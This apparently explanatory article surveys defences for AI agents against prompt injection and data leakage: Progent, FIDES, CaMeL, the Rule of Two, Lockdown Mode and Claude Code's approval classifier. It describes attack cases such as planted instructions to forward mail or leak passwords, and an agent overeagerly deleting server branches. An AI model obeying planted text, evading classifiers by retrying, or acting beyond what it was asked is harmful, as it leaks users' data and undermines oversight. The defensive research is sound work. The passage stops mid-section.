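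When the agent wants to visit a new site, a gating function first decides whether the site is relevant to the task. The gate is a variant of the User Alignment Critic, a model that reviews the agent's proposed actions. It does not see untrusted web content, so an attacker cannot give it instructions directly, but a compromised agent still chooses which sites to propose. Ordinary browser code enforces the list of allowed sites, but a model decides which sites are on it. A separate fixed check allows model-written URLs only if they are known and public, because a URL can contain stolen data.

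When Parker described the design on December 8, 2025, Google had built a simpler version that tracked only the read-writable set. Parker said Google would tune the system after seeing how it interacted with users' tasks. The agent, called auto browse, reached users on January 28, 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026).

Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested Chrome at about that time. It read embedded frames from other sites but read other tabs only with the user's permission. They found no prompt injection that worked on it, though they did not try sophisticated ones. Chrome may have read the frames because it was not yet restricting what the model read, or because the gate had classified them as relevant. Roesner and Kohlbrenner also found it unclear how Chrome determines relevance and how well that process would withstand malicious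 input.

It is still hard to tell how much of the design is in use. In August 2026, Berschadski wrote that Google was extending Chrome's site isolation by limiting agents to relevant origins, without mentioning separate sets for reading and writing. The source code of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, contains switches for confirming visits to new origins. One of them enables a trial mode that requests a verdict and only logs it, but the code does not show which settings Google has turned on for users. Meanwhile the agent has spread. By October 2026, paying subscribers in India could use it on desktop and Android, as Kanchwala reported in *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?*

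A newer proposal would restrict agents that control the browser from outside. Many of them use WebDriver BiDi, a protocol made for automated software testing that gives them almost unlimited control. According to Europa Press' *Google propone un sistema de permisos en Chrome para restringir las acciones* (2026), Chromium engineers want to add restricted sessions in which an agent starts with only default permissions and must request more. A list would set which sites it may visit, which commands it may send and which events it may receive, and the user could revoke permissions during the session. The work is at an early stage, and one unsolved problem is that permission to click on a page covers every button, and the browser cannot distinguish an ordinary button from one that deletes data.

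### Progent's rules on tool calls

Tool calls avoid part of that problem because they have names and labelled arguments. A rule can treat `delete_file` differently from `read_file`, and an email to Alice differently from an email to Bob. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that checks every tool call against such rules. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under stated conditions on its arguments. As in Cedar, rules that forbid a call override rules that allow it, and a call is blocked unless a rule allows it. A blocked call returns an error message, so the agent can try something else.

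In their main example, a user asks an agent to do what an email from Alice says. The email turns out to ask for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's Slack account. The rules change as the agent learns more:

1. From the user's request alone, a language model writes a policy that allows only a search for that email.
2. The email shows that the agent also needs to read mail, look up Slack details and post a message. The model proposes adding those tools.
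3. The agent learns that the user's Slack name is `alice`, and the model restricts Slack messages to that recipient.
4. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to `eve@evil.com`. The policy has no rule that allows sending email, so Progent blocks the call. The agent then posts the summary as planned.

After step 3, the policy looks like this in simplified notation:

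```
allow search_emails   when sender == "alice@gmail.com"
                       and subject == "TODOs for the week"
allow read_emails     when recent == 20
allow get_slack_info
allow send_slack_msg  when to == "alice"
```

A model that reads planted text could be talked into adding a rule for sending email, which is the weakness that Xiang and colleagues identified. The current version of Progent deals with this by comparing the old and new policies. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ is a *narrowing* if

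A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

and otherwise an *expansion*. A solver, a program that decides logical formulas, looks for any call that the new policy would allow and the old one would not. If there is none, Progent applies the change automatically. If there is one, the change needs approval. Step 3 is a narrowing, and step 2 is an expansion. So is any attempt to add email in step 4, however innocent the model thinks it is. The set of allowed calls can therefore only shrink between approvals.

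The guarantee covers permissions but does little to ensure they are the right ones. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's protection depends on correct and complete policies, and that it does not address attacks on the agent's text output. Shi and colleagues acknowledge both limits. They also exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as hidden text from a seller that leads a shopping agent to prefer one valid product over another.

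### How well Progent has done in tests

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark by Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) that simulates an office workspace, Slack, travel booking and online banking. Its 97 user tasks are ordinary requests such as paying a bill. Its attacker goals include sending money to a stranger or forwarding a security code. Debenedetti and colleagues paired every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting, which gave 629 security cases. The benchmark has since grown to more than 900 security cases, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

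In each case, the benchmark plants the attacker's instructions where an outsider could plausibly put them, such as in an email or a calendar entry. Ordinary code then inspects the simulated accounts to check whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge because an injection that misleads the agent might also mislead the judge. The *attack success rate* is the share of cases in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal.

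When the agent was GPT-4o, a model from 2024, Progent reduced this rate from 39.9% to 1.0% and kept the agent about as useful as before. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

Progent approved every expansion automatically in these tests, to simulate a careless user, so the figures don't measure the benefit of refusing expansions. A policy that the model wrote at the start and never changed already reduced the rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%, so most of the protection came from deciding what the task needed before the agent read anything untrusted. When people reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, the rate was zero. Only 6% of policy changes required approval, but Xiang and colleagues found that few AgentDojo tasks require a change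 of plan, so an agent doing less predictable work might need approval much more often.

Progent also helped models that were already hard to mislead. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in 6.8% of cases without Progent and 0.5% with it.

A fixed set of attacks can make a defence look better than it is, because a real attacker can study the defence first. Debenedetti and colleagues warned about this and designed AgentDojo so that researchers could add *adaptive* attacks, which target a particular defence. Shi and colleagues ran some against Progent themselves. In June 2026, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues also tested Progent against adaptive attacks in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model whose weights anyone can download, both as the agent and to write Progent's policies.

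The adaptive attack was a hand-written text that presented the malicious action as a routine, already authorised step, so that the policy-writing model would allow it. The table gives attack success rates averaged over three runs.

| Setting | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
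| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent clearly stopped most of the standard attacks. The adaptive result is much weaker evidence, because the low figure may partly reflect a poor attack. The adaptive attack succeeded less often than the standard one, and Narisetty and colleagues suspect that its milder wording made the agent itself less likely to obey. The workspace row is not evidence about Progent, because the model ignored the planted instructions there even without a defence. Without that row, the three averages are about 39%, 6% and 4%.

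The test was also small. It used eight user tasks from each setting, so Slack contributed only 40 cases per run, and its fall from 10.8% to 4.2% is a difference of two or three cases per run. Repeating the same cases three times shows that the result is stable, but not that it would hold for other tasks. *guardscope* (2026) calls this the only published adaptive test of a policy-based monitor. That overlooks the tests by Progent's own developers, but there are few such tests. Because this one used a single weak model and a single attack template, it does not show how Progent would fare against an attacker who optimises the text by computer, or who reaches the goal using only calls that the policy allows.

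The protection also reduced the share of user tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. Shi and colleagues saw no comparable loss with GPT-4o. A small model probably writes worse policies, which block legitimate work, so the loss may depend heavily on which model writes the policies.

### The auditor's summary under these limits

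Suppose the company applies all of this to the finance assistant. The assistant has its own identity and a token that expires at the end of the day. It can read the quarter's totals in the database but not the data of individual customers. It can search only the finance folder of the mailbox, and a custodian holds the mail password. A rule on the email tool allows only Alice's address. The assistant can't carry out a planted instruction to send the customer ledger to Bob, because it can neither read the ledger nor email him.

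The assistant still has to read the finance folder, because some of the figures exist only in email. If the folder also contains a discussion of planned redundancies, the assistant might add it to the summary as helpful background, or because of a planted instruction to include "full context". The rule on recipients would allow the email, even though Alice is entitled to the quarter's figures but not to everything else in the folder.

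Giving the assistant more places to send data makes this worse. If it may also post progress updates to a company-wide Slack channel, unpublished results could end up there. Abaev and colleagues illustrate the general pattern with an assistant that attaches documents to meeting reminders. It needs access to files and email, which together are enough to send private files to an attacker. Restricting the recipients stops that theft but not the leak to Alice.

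A narrower token cannot fix this, because the task requires both reading and sending. The check on the outgoing message would have to consider where the message's contents came from. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) describes a system, *SOPGuard*, that does this for browsers. It labels text with the site it came from and compares that label with the site where the agent is about to enter the text.

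## Limits on where data may go after the agent has read them

SOPGuard's labels are an example of *information-flow control*, which labels data and restricts where the data, and anything derived from them, may go. Once an access rule has let the finance assistant open the discussion of redundancies, a flow rule determines where the assistant can send what it writes afterwards. Lahjouji and Colaco recommend flow control to builders who can adopt only one advanced privacy mechanism. It is the only mechanism in their survey that covers both leaks from combining data and inferences drawn across sessions.

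### Denning's lattice

*A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) addressed a gap in the access controls of its time, which checked each attempt to open a file but did not track where the file's contents went afterward. A program with permission to read a secret file could copy it into a file that anyone could open.

Denning gives every object a security class, which works as a label. A → B means that information in class A may flow into class B, and A ⊕ B is the class of anything computed from data in A and B together. Suppose a program computes a value from objects a₁ to aₙ and stores it in object b. If ℓ(x) is the label of x, the flow is secure only if

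ℓ(a₁) ⊕ ℓ(a₂) ⊕ … ⊕ ℓ(aₙ) → ℓ(b)

The classes form a *lattice*, an ordering in which any two classes have a least upper bound, the least restrictive class into which both may flow. The operator ⊕ returns this class. In one of Denning's examples, each label is a set of words chosen from "medical", "financial" and "criminal". A report based on medical and financial records gets the label {medical, financial} and may flow only into objects whose label contains both words. The label is the same whether the program adds, copies or summarises the data. This makes the rule usable with language models, because nobody has to work out how the model turned its prompt into an answer.

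Two models from the 1970s apply this idea to whole programs. The Bell–LaPadula model, developed for the US Department of Defense, protects secrecy. Each program p has a clearance. It may read object a only if ℓ(a) → ℓ(p), and may write to object b only if ℓ(p) → ℓ(b). A program with secret clearance can therefore read a confidential file but cannot write to it. The rule applies even when the employee running the program is trustworthy, because the program may be less so. *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) explains that when nobody knows what a program does, one has to assume that everything it reads flows into everything it writes.

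The Biba model protects the *integrity* of data, meaning it prevents improper changes. It reverses both directions, so a program may not read data less trustworthy than itself or write to data more trustworthy than itself. In Sandhu's example of a payroll system, secrecy prevents an employee from finding out the boss's salary, and integrity prevents the employee from changing their own.

An agent needs both secrecy rules, which keep the customer ledger from reaching Bob, and integrity rules, which keep a stranger's email from determining who gets the ledger.

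### Labels in the auditor task

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, adapt these ideas to agents. In one version, each piece of data has an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a list of the people who may read it. Two rules give the label of anything the agent derives from several pieces:

- The result is trusted only if everything that went into it is trusted.
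- A person may read the result only if they may read everything that went into it. The new set of readers is the intersection of the old ones.

Before the agent sends anything, ordinary code checks the labels against one or both of these conditions:

- **Trusted action:** only trusted data influenced the decision to send and the choice of recipient.
- **Permitted flow:** recipients ⊆ readers(content).

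Suppose the assistant reads the quarter's totals and then opens an email from a stranger. The label of its prompt changes like this:

| What enters the prompt | Label of the new item | Label of the whole prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The manager's request | Trusted; anyone | Trusted; anyone |
| The quarter's totals | Trusted; manager, treasurer, Alice | Trusted; manager, treasurer, Alice |
| The stranger's email | Untrusted; manager, stranger | Untrusted; manager |

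After the second step, the assistant can send the summary to Alice, because the prompt is trusted and she is one of its readers. After the third step, it can't send her anything unless an exception is made, because only the manager is in both sets of readers and the prompt is no longer trusted.

If the stranger's email contained an instruction to copy in Bob, the checks have stopped it without anyone having to recognise the attack. But the result would be the same if the email had only advertised office chairs. The software can't tell whether the assistant used any of the email in the summary, and it might not have, so the software treats whatever the model writes next as derived from the whole prompt.

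Flow control can also stop leaks when there is no attacker. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered mail. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who may not see the figures yet, has asked about them. Once the agent has read both emails, the label of its reply is

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

and it cannot answer Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco in, he would be one of the readers and the reply could go out.

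This protection depends on which conditions the company requires. A sample policy in the same article allows a Microsoft Teams message if *either* condition holds. The rule is looser because an attacker cannot have caused a disclosure that no untrusted data influenced. Costa and colleagues say such a disclosure can be assumed to be intentional.

That assumption is sound against prompt injection but weaker against an overeager agent. If the company labels its internal mail as trusted, the assistant's prompt remains trusted even after it reads the discussion of redundancies. The looser rule would then let the assistant add the redundancies to Alice's summary. Requiring both conditions would prevent this, but it would also block the harmless summary once the discussion was in the prompt. Under the looser rule, whether Alice learns about the redundancies depends on the model's judgment.

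### Label creep and its exceptions

The stranger's email shows how labels tend to become more restrictive over time, a problem known as label creep. The problem predates Denning's paper. In a scheme from 1969, opening a file raised its label to that of the most secret material the user had open. If someone writing a confidential document looked up a word in an unclassified dictionary, the dictionary became confidential. Once a colleague used it for a top-secret briefing, it became top secret, and people without that clearance could no longer open it.

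An agent's prompt accumulates material as the task goes on, along with the labels on that material. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that eventually every piece of data carries every label, which makes the labels useless. It suggests using labels that estimate how much an output reveals about each input. Costa and colleagues describe another approach, in which software identifies which messages influenced an answer and has the model write the answer again from those messages alone. The second answer can then carry a narrower label that covers only what the model read to write it.

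Most systems also allow two kinds of exception. *Declassification* permits a specified release of secret data, such as giving Alice a total calculated from a ledger she may not see. *Endorsement* lets the agent treat certain untrusted data as trusted for a given purpose. For example, the manager might recognise the stranger as a new customer and allow the assistant to act on the email.

A company has to decide who may grant these exceptions. The agent is a poor choice because an attacker who misleads it could then lift the restriction. Sandhu describes an older arrangement in which secret data may reach the public only through a sanitising program. This works if someone has checked the program, which is realistic for one that adds up invoices but much harder for one that evaluates prose.

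In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues let the user endorse data. Suppose an email lists ten tasks. If the user endorses the email, the agent can carry out all ten without asking again, instead of seeking approval ten times. But if the email also contains a malicious eleventh task, the user has to spot it before endorsing the list. Kolluri and colleagues chose not to offer a similar blanket option for declassification. Their system asks the user about each release of private information, because whether to allow it depends heavily on the situation.

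The user may not be entitled to decide where the data go, either. Zhou and Zhang point out that organisations and resource owners can set limits beyond the user's own. The finance manager can probably vouch for a customer's email, but the redundancy plan may belong to the personnel department, in which case the manager's consent would not be enough to share it.

Some systems use a model to help decide whether data may be sent. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), a model checks outgoing text when the agent tries to send sensitive records to an unknown recipient. The checker has access to all the records that may have influenced the message, which helps it recognise a paraphrase or a coded reference, but it is still a soft control. *SafeFlow* (2026) gives its model less power. The model can point to evidence in the text, but its explanation alone cannot authorise a release.

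### CaMeL's separate planner

CaMeL, a system described in Google DeepMind's paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), avoids much of the label creep by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans the task. It builds on the Dual LLM pattern, which the software developer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. In that pattern, a privileged model has tools but never receives untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's results by name, for example as `$email-summary-1`, without receiving their contents.

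*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes a flaw that DeepMind found in this pattern. If the quarantined model has to find a recipient's address in meeting notes, an instruction in the notes can make it return the attacker's address. The privileged model then sends the document to that address without having read the malicious text.

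CaMeL adds a program and a set of checks. For the auditor task, the planning model might write this:

```
totals  = read_database("quarter_totals")
thread  = search_mail("auditor contact")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find the auditor's address",
                                thread, output=EmailAddress)
send_email(recipient=address, subject="Quarterly summary",
           body=totals)
```

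The system would then work through the task as follows:

1. The planning model writes the program from the manager's request alone. It uses a restricted version of the programming language Python.
2. An interpreter, ordinary software that carries out the program, fetches the totals and tags them with their source and permitted readers. Willison's account calls these tags *capabilities*. They are closer to Denning's labels than to Hardy's unforgeable references.
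3. The interpreter fetches the email thread and tags it as coming from outside.
4. The quarantined model reads the thread and returns an address. The interpreter records that the address came from the thread, so it counts as untrusted too.
5. Before sending, the interpreter applies the policy for `send_email`. If the address is on a list that the company trusts, the email goes out. Otherwise the system can ask the manager.

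An instruction planted in the thread cannot add a step to the program, because the planning model finishes writing the program before the system opens the thread. The instruction could still cause the quarantined model to return Bob's address, but the check in step 5 would catch that. The arrangement also protects privacy, because the planning model's provider receives the request but none of the mail or figures. A company could use a hosted model for planning and run a smaller quarantined model on its own machines.

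According to Hyland-Wood and colleagues, CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark with provable security, while an undefended system solved 84%. That is a modest loss for a guarantee of this kind, though it may be larger when the agent has to change its plan after reading something. The guarantee also assumes that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy and that the policies are right.

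Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. The DeepMind paper acknowledges this and adds that frequent requests for approval tire users out. Willison still finds such policies hard to think through after two decades in application security, and he doubts that ordinary users will manage. The work seems manageable for a company with one finance assistant and a few tools, but a personal assistant that connects to whatever its owner installs would be much harder to cover.

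### How FIDES hides less from the planner

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps the ordinary agent loop. When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares the result's labels with the prompt's label. It puts any data that would make the prompt's label more restrictive into a variable, and the planning model sees only the variable's name and the rest of the result. In a list of bank transactions, for example, the model might see the dates and amounts but not the descriptions, which an outsider could have written.

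The model can pass a variable to a tool without opening it, or have a quarantined model extract something from it. It can also open the variable, but this changes the label of the whole prompt. In the auditor task, the assistant could leave the stranger's email in a variable, so its prompt would remain trusted and it could still write to Alice.

Costa and colleagues also limit the type of answer that the quarantined model can give. Suppose a user wants the agent to create a calendar entry if any of three emails contains a meeting request. The quarantined model may answer only yes or no. A company can decide to let the agent act on that answer, even though it comes from untrusted mail, because a yes or no cannot contain a new instruction. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details into another variable, which goes to the calendar tool without the planning model reading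 it. An attacker could still change the yes to a no, or supply the wrong time.

The table shows results on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The attack figures are the number of successful attacks after Costa and colleagues reviewed them by hand. The percentages are the share of user tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
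| Ordinary agent, no checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, with label checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with label checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The zeros are due to the label checks, which stopped every attack even on an ordinary agent. Without them, FIDES let 21 attacks through because nothing prevented the model from opening a variable and continuing. FIDES helps the agent complete more tasks. With checks on, it completed an average of 50% across the four settings, compared with 42% for the ordinary agent. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, used the variables better and widened that advantage to 16 points.

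Both figures are far below the 84% that the ordinary agent achieved without checks. Part of the loss is deliberate, because many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids for untrusted files. Other failures came from GPT-4o confusing variable names or opening data it didn't need.

The zeros are also partly due to how Costa and colleagues assigned the labels. They marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, which cleanly tests whether the checks work once the labels are right. A company has no list of the places where attackers will write. CaMeL's smaller loss on the same benchmark doesn't show that it is the better system, because the two results come from separate experiments with different policies.

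Kolluri and colleagues, who include several of the FIDES researchers, argue that such comparisons overstate the drawbacks of flow control. Real agents often ask for approval before any consequential action, but the scores for undefended agents ignore the need for these approvals. With o3-mini, a small reasoning model, an agent that had to ask before every such action completed 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks without needing a person. FIDES completed 50.1%, because its labels showed that many actions needed no approval. Prudentia, which Kolluri and colleagues built on FIDES, completed 59.1%.

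Prudentia gets this improvement by telling the planning model about the labels and policies. Before opening a variable, the model must explain why it needs the contents and list the calls it plans to make afterwards. Enforcement stays as strict because the same code checks every call. A model that plans badly will cause more interruptions, but it can't approve its own exceptions.

Kolluri and colleagues also tested Prudentia on simulated versions of GitLab and Reddit. Attacks diverted an ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and site, but never diverted Prudentia, which also never needed approval. However, the users' tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, neither of which requires the agent to read what strangers have written.

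### Flow control in products

Microsoft began offering FIDES to developers in 2026 as an experimental part of its Agent Framework. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an attack on an agent that sorts bug reports. A public report contains a hidden request to read a file of passwords and post its contents as a comment. The framework labels the report untrusted and public. If the model obeys and opens the file, the framework allows this but labels the contents private. The agent's prompt is now both untrusted and private, and the comment tool accepts only public data, so the framework blocks the comment or asks the user about it.

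The default settings are weaker than the example suggests. If a developer forgets to label a tool, the framework treats its output as trusted and public, the opposite of the fail-safe default Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. Microsoft says there is room for a stricter default and has asked developers whether they want one. Label creep also remains a problem. Once an untrusted report has entered the prompt, the rest of the run stays untrusted unless the developer removes the report. Another default setting reduces this problem by hiding untrusted results in variables.

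GitHub has added experimental flow control to Copilot CLI, its command-line coding agent. GitHub's server for connecting agents to code repositories can now supply labels. The flow control does not yet cover all tools or servers from other companies. To connect an unlabelled server through Microsoft's gateway, a developer has to describe each tool's output, write a function that passes labels from inputs to results, and write or choose a policy. This work may be the largest obstacle to wider use, because companies connect agents to many tools and somebody has to do it for each one.

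Research systems have relaxed some of the early restrictions. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) lets a model keep using tools after it has read untrusted data, and uses labels to limit which calls it may make. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes Agent-Sentry, which tracks whether untrusted sources have influenced the sensitive arguments of a call. This finer tracking could let the assistant send the summary after reading the stranger's email if the email had not affected the address.

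### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

A developer who cannot label every piece of data can apply a rougher version of the same idea to the whole agent. Willison (2025) warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* against combining three things in one agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. If an agent has all three, an attacker who can get text in front of it may be able to make it fetch private data and send them out.

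In terms of labels, the trifecta is a prompt marked both untrusted and private, connected to a public channel. FIDES uses what the agent has read so far to determine whether that combination has arisen. Willison's test needs only a list of the agent's tools, so it is easy to apply, but it also flags an agent that could read untrusted mail and never does.

Meta turned this warning into a design rule. Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent that works without supervision may have at most two of these properties in one session:

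- **A:** It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** It changes state or communicates externally.

Property C is broader than Willison's third condition because it includes actions such as deleting a file, which can do harm without leaking anything. Meta intends the rule to apply until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

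The auditor's assistant has all three properties, since it reads outside mail (A), has access to the company's accounts (B) and sends email (C). The company could remove A by letting the assistant read only mail from trusted senders. Removing B would leave it without the figures it needs. The company could restrict C by allowing email only to trusted recipients, or by having a person check each draft. For this task, a fixed list of recipients is probably the easiest option.

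An agent can also change its configuration during a session. In Meta's example, it first browses the web without access to private data (A and C). It then gains access to internal systems but permanently loses the ability to communicate externally (A and B). The order matters because what the agent read on the web stays in its prompt.

The Rule of Two limits the worst consequences of prompt injection, but an agent can satisfy it and still cause harm. An agent with only B and C reads nothing from strangers, but it can email the wrong file. Meta says that the rule does not cover agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a design can fail if a user confirms a warning without reading it.

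### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI offers a version of this restriction as a setting called Lockdown Mode. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it in February for business, education and healthcare customers, and OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts in June. The setting is meant for people whom determined attackers are more likely to target, such as executives and security staff.

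ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode closes outbound channels with fixed rules, so no model has to decide whether a request is suspicious. Since a web address can carry stolen data, ChatGPT reads only stored copies of web pages in this mode, and browsing sends no live request outside OpenAI's network.

OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* lists the other restrictions. ChatGPT cannot retrieve images from the web, and may not show images in ordinary answers. It cannot download files for analysis, and code written in its Canvas editor cannot connect to the network. Deep research and agent mode are turned off. Users can still upload files and generate images. Search results may be out of date or missing. For the auditor task, losing agent mode would be worse than getting stale search results.

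In company workspaces, administrators decide which connected apps, and which actions within them, stay available in Lockdown Mode. OpenAI advises them not to allow actions that write data unless they are sure that a malicious person won't see the result. An administrator could still allow a mail app to send messages, which would reopen a way for data to leave. Lockdown Mode also doesn't change network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so it doesn't protect code that a user gives to Codex. On a personal account, the user can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat.

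Willison notes in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* that the existence of this mode implies that ChatGPT's default settings don't provide robust protection against a determined attacker. OpenAI's announcement supports this reading. It says that some network features carry risks that the industry's safeguards do not yet fully address, and it labels those features "Elevated Risk".

Planted text can distort an answer even when every outbound channel is closed. Suppose a customer sends the manager a spreadsheet containing a hidden instruction for ChatGPT to report that no payments are overdue. The manager uploads the file in Lockdown Mode and asks for a summary. ChatGPT might repeat the false statement, and Lockdown Mode would not prevent this, because the answer goes only to the manager. OpenAI warns that instructions in uploaded files or stored web pages can still affect ChatGPT's answers.

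### False content, wrong labels and indirect leaks

More precise flow control has the same difficulty with false content. Costa and colleagues describe an email containing an instruction for the quarantined model to produce an empty summary. FIDES can send that summary without violating its policy, because the user asked for one and the recipient is allowed to read it. AgentDojo's automatic checker counted some cases of altered text as successful attacks, but Costa and colleagues left them out of their totals because the agent's steps had not changed and no secret had leaked. That is reasonable for a test of flow control, but altered text could still do harm, for example if it led a company to send its auditor a false figure.

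A stricter policy could require the content of a message to be trusted, as well as the decision to send it. The agent then could not forward a summary of outside mail without an endorsement, which would rule out much of what people want from an email assistant.

Wrong labels are harder to guard against, because the checks depend on them. GitHub's server labels files from private repositories as trusted. If an employee pastes text from a public website into a private repository, any instruction hidden in that text is labelled as trusted too. Labelling private repositories as untrusted would avoid this, but it would also stop the agent from acting on much of the company's documentation. Labels that list who may read the data can also be wrong, for example when someone has accidentally left a folder open to the whole company.

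Some information also leaks without any data passing from one place to another. Denning called this an *implicit flow* and gave a one-line example:

if a = 0 then b := 0

If b was not zero beforehand, anyone who can read b afterwards can tell whether a was zero, even though the program never copied a. The email sign-off that revealed a customer's bankruptcy is a leak of this kind. An agent also leaks data this way when secret data affect which tool it calls.

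FIDES does not prevent such leaks. Its secrecy guarantee covers data that pass directly into a message or file. Someone who can watch the sequence of tool calls may still learn something from the agent's choices. The guarantee also excludes side channels, such as the timing of the agent's actions. Costa and colleagues judged a stronger guarantee too restrictive, because once the agent might have read a secret, it could no longer write anywhere outsiders can see.

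*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal study of agent programs, criticises this compromise. It argues that the guarantee is weakest where data and control are interchangeable, because control decisions can then leak data efficiently. Data and control are interchangeable in an agent's prompt, since any text in it can change what the agent does next. A single choice between two tools reveals at most one bit, but an agent may make hundreds of tool calls while handling one request.

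## Approval of actions by people and by models

Access rules and labels cannot determine what a user meant. Anthropic describes a user who asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a code repository, and copies of it can exist on the user's computer and on a server shared with colleagues. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected those that matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have wanted to delete only the local copies.

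A fixed rule that forbids deleting branches on the server also blocks deletions the user asks for, while a rule that permits deletion also permits mistaken deletions. Either the user or a second model acting in the user's place therefore has to interpret the request and approve or reject each action.

### Relevance and authorisation

An action is relevant if it helps with the task, and authorised if the user has agreed to it. Deleting branches from the server, for example, is relevant to a clean-up. Most overeager actions are relevant, so a reviewer who checks only for relevance will approve them. In the auditor task, the full customer ledger might well help the auditor, but the manager asked the assistant to send a summary.

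Anthropic instructs its reviewing model to treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Under these instructions, "can we fix this?" is a question, not an order. "Cancel my job" doesn't authorise the agent to cancel the job with the most similar name, which may belong to a colleague.

Nobody could apply this standard literally, because an agent makes many choices its user never mentioned, such as which file to open first, and would be useless if it needed consent for each one. The reviewer therefore has to judge which of these choices matter.

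### Approval fatigue

Claude Code originally asked users for approval before it ran commands or modified files. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of these requests, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) put the figure at 97%. Most commands are safe and deserve approval, so these rates don't prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents and only 3% of requests for individual permissions. Fatigue may explain part of this difference, though a plan also contains more to disagree with than a single command does.

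Many users turn off approval requests. By June 2026, about half of the users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks.

### How auto mode handles an action

Auto mode hands most of these approvals to a second model, the classifier. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced it as a research preview for customers on the Team plan. In the March design, an action goes through these steps:

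1. Ordinary code checks the action against a fixed list of tools that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files. Those run at once, as do actions that the user has allowed through a narrow rule. Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as one that allows any Python script, because the most dangerous commands would otherwise skip the review.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review. Reviewing each edit would slow routine work, and version control lets the user inspect the changes later.
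3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools. Its first stage answers only yes or no to blocking the action, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If the answer is no, the action runs.
4. If the first stage flags the action, a second stage considers the same material but reasons before it decides.
5. If the second stage also decides to block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way instead of working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops the agent and turns to the user. If no user is present, it ends the process.

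The limits in step 5 matter because each retry is another chance to get past the classifier. If every attempt had an independent 17% chance of success, an agent would succeed within three attempts 43% of the time. Real attempts at the same goal resemble each other, so the true figure is probably lower.

The classifier's prompt contains more than twenty default rules about what to block, such as mass deletion, disabling logs, and sending data to a service the user never specified. By default, the classifier treats only the user's current repository as trusted. A company can mark its own servers as trusted too and change the rules.

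When Claude delegates part of a task to a second agent, that agent receives Claude's instruction where a user's request would normally be. This would make any delegated task look authorised, so the classifier reviews the instruction before the handover. It also reviews the second agent's actions at the end, but if it finds a problem then, it only attaches a warning to the results.

### What the classifier does not receive

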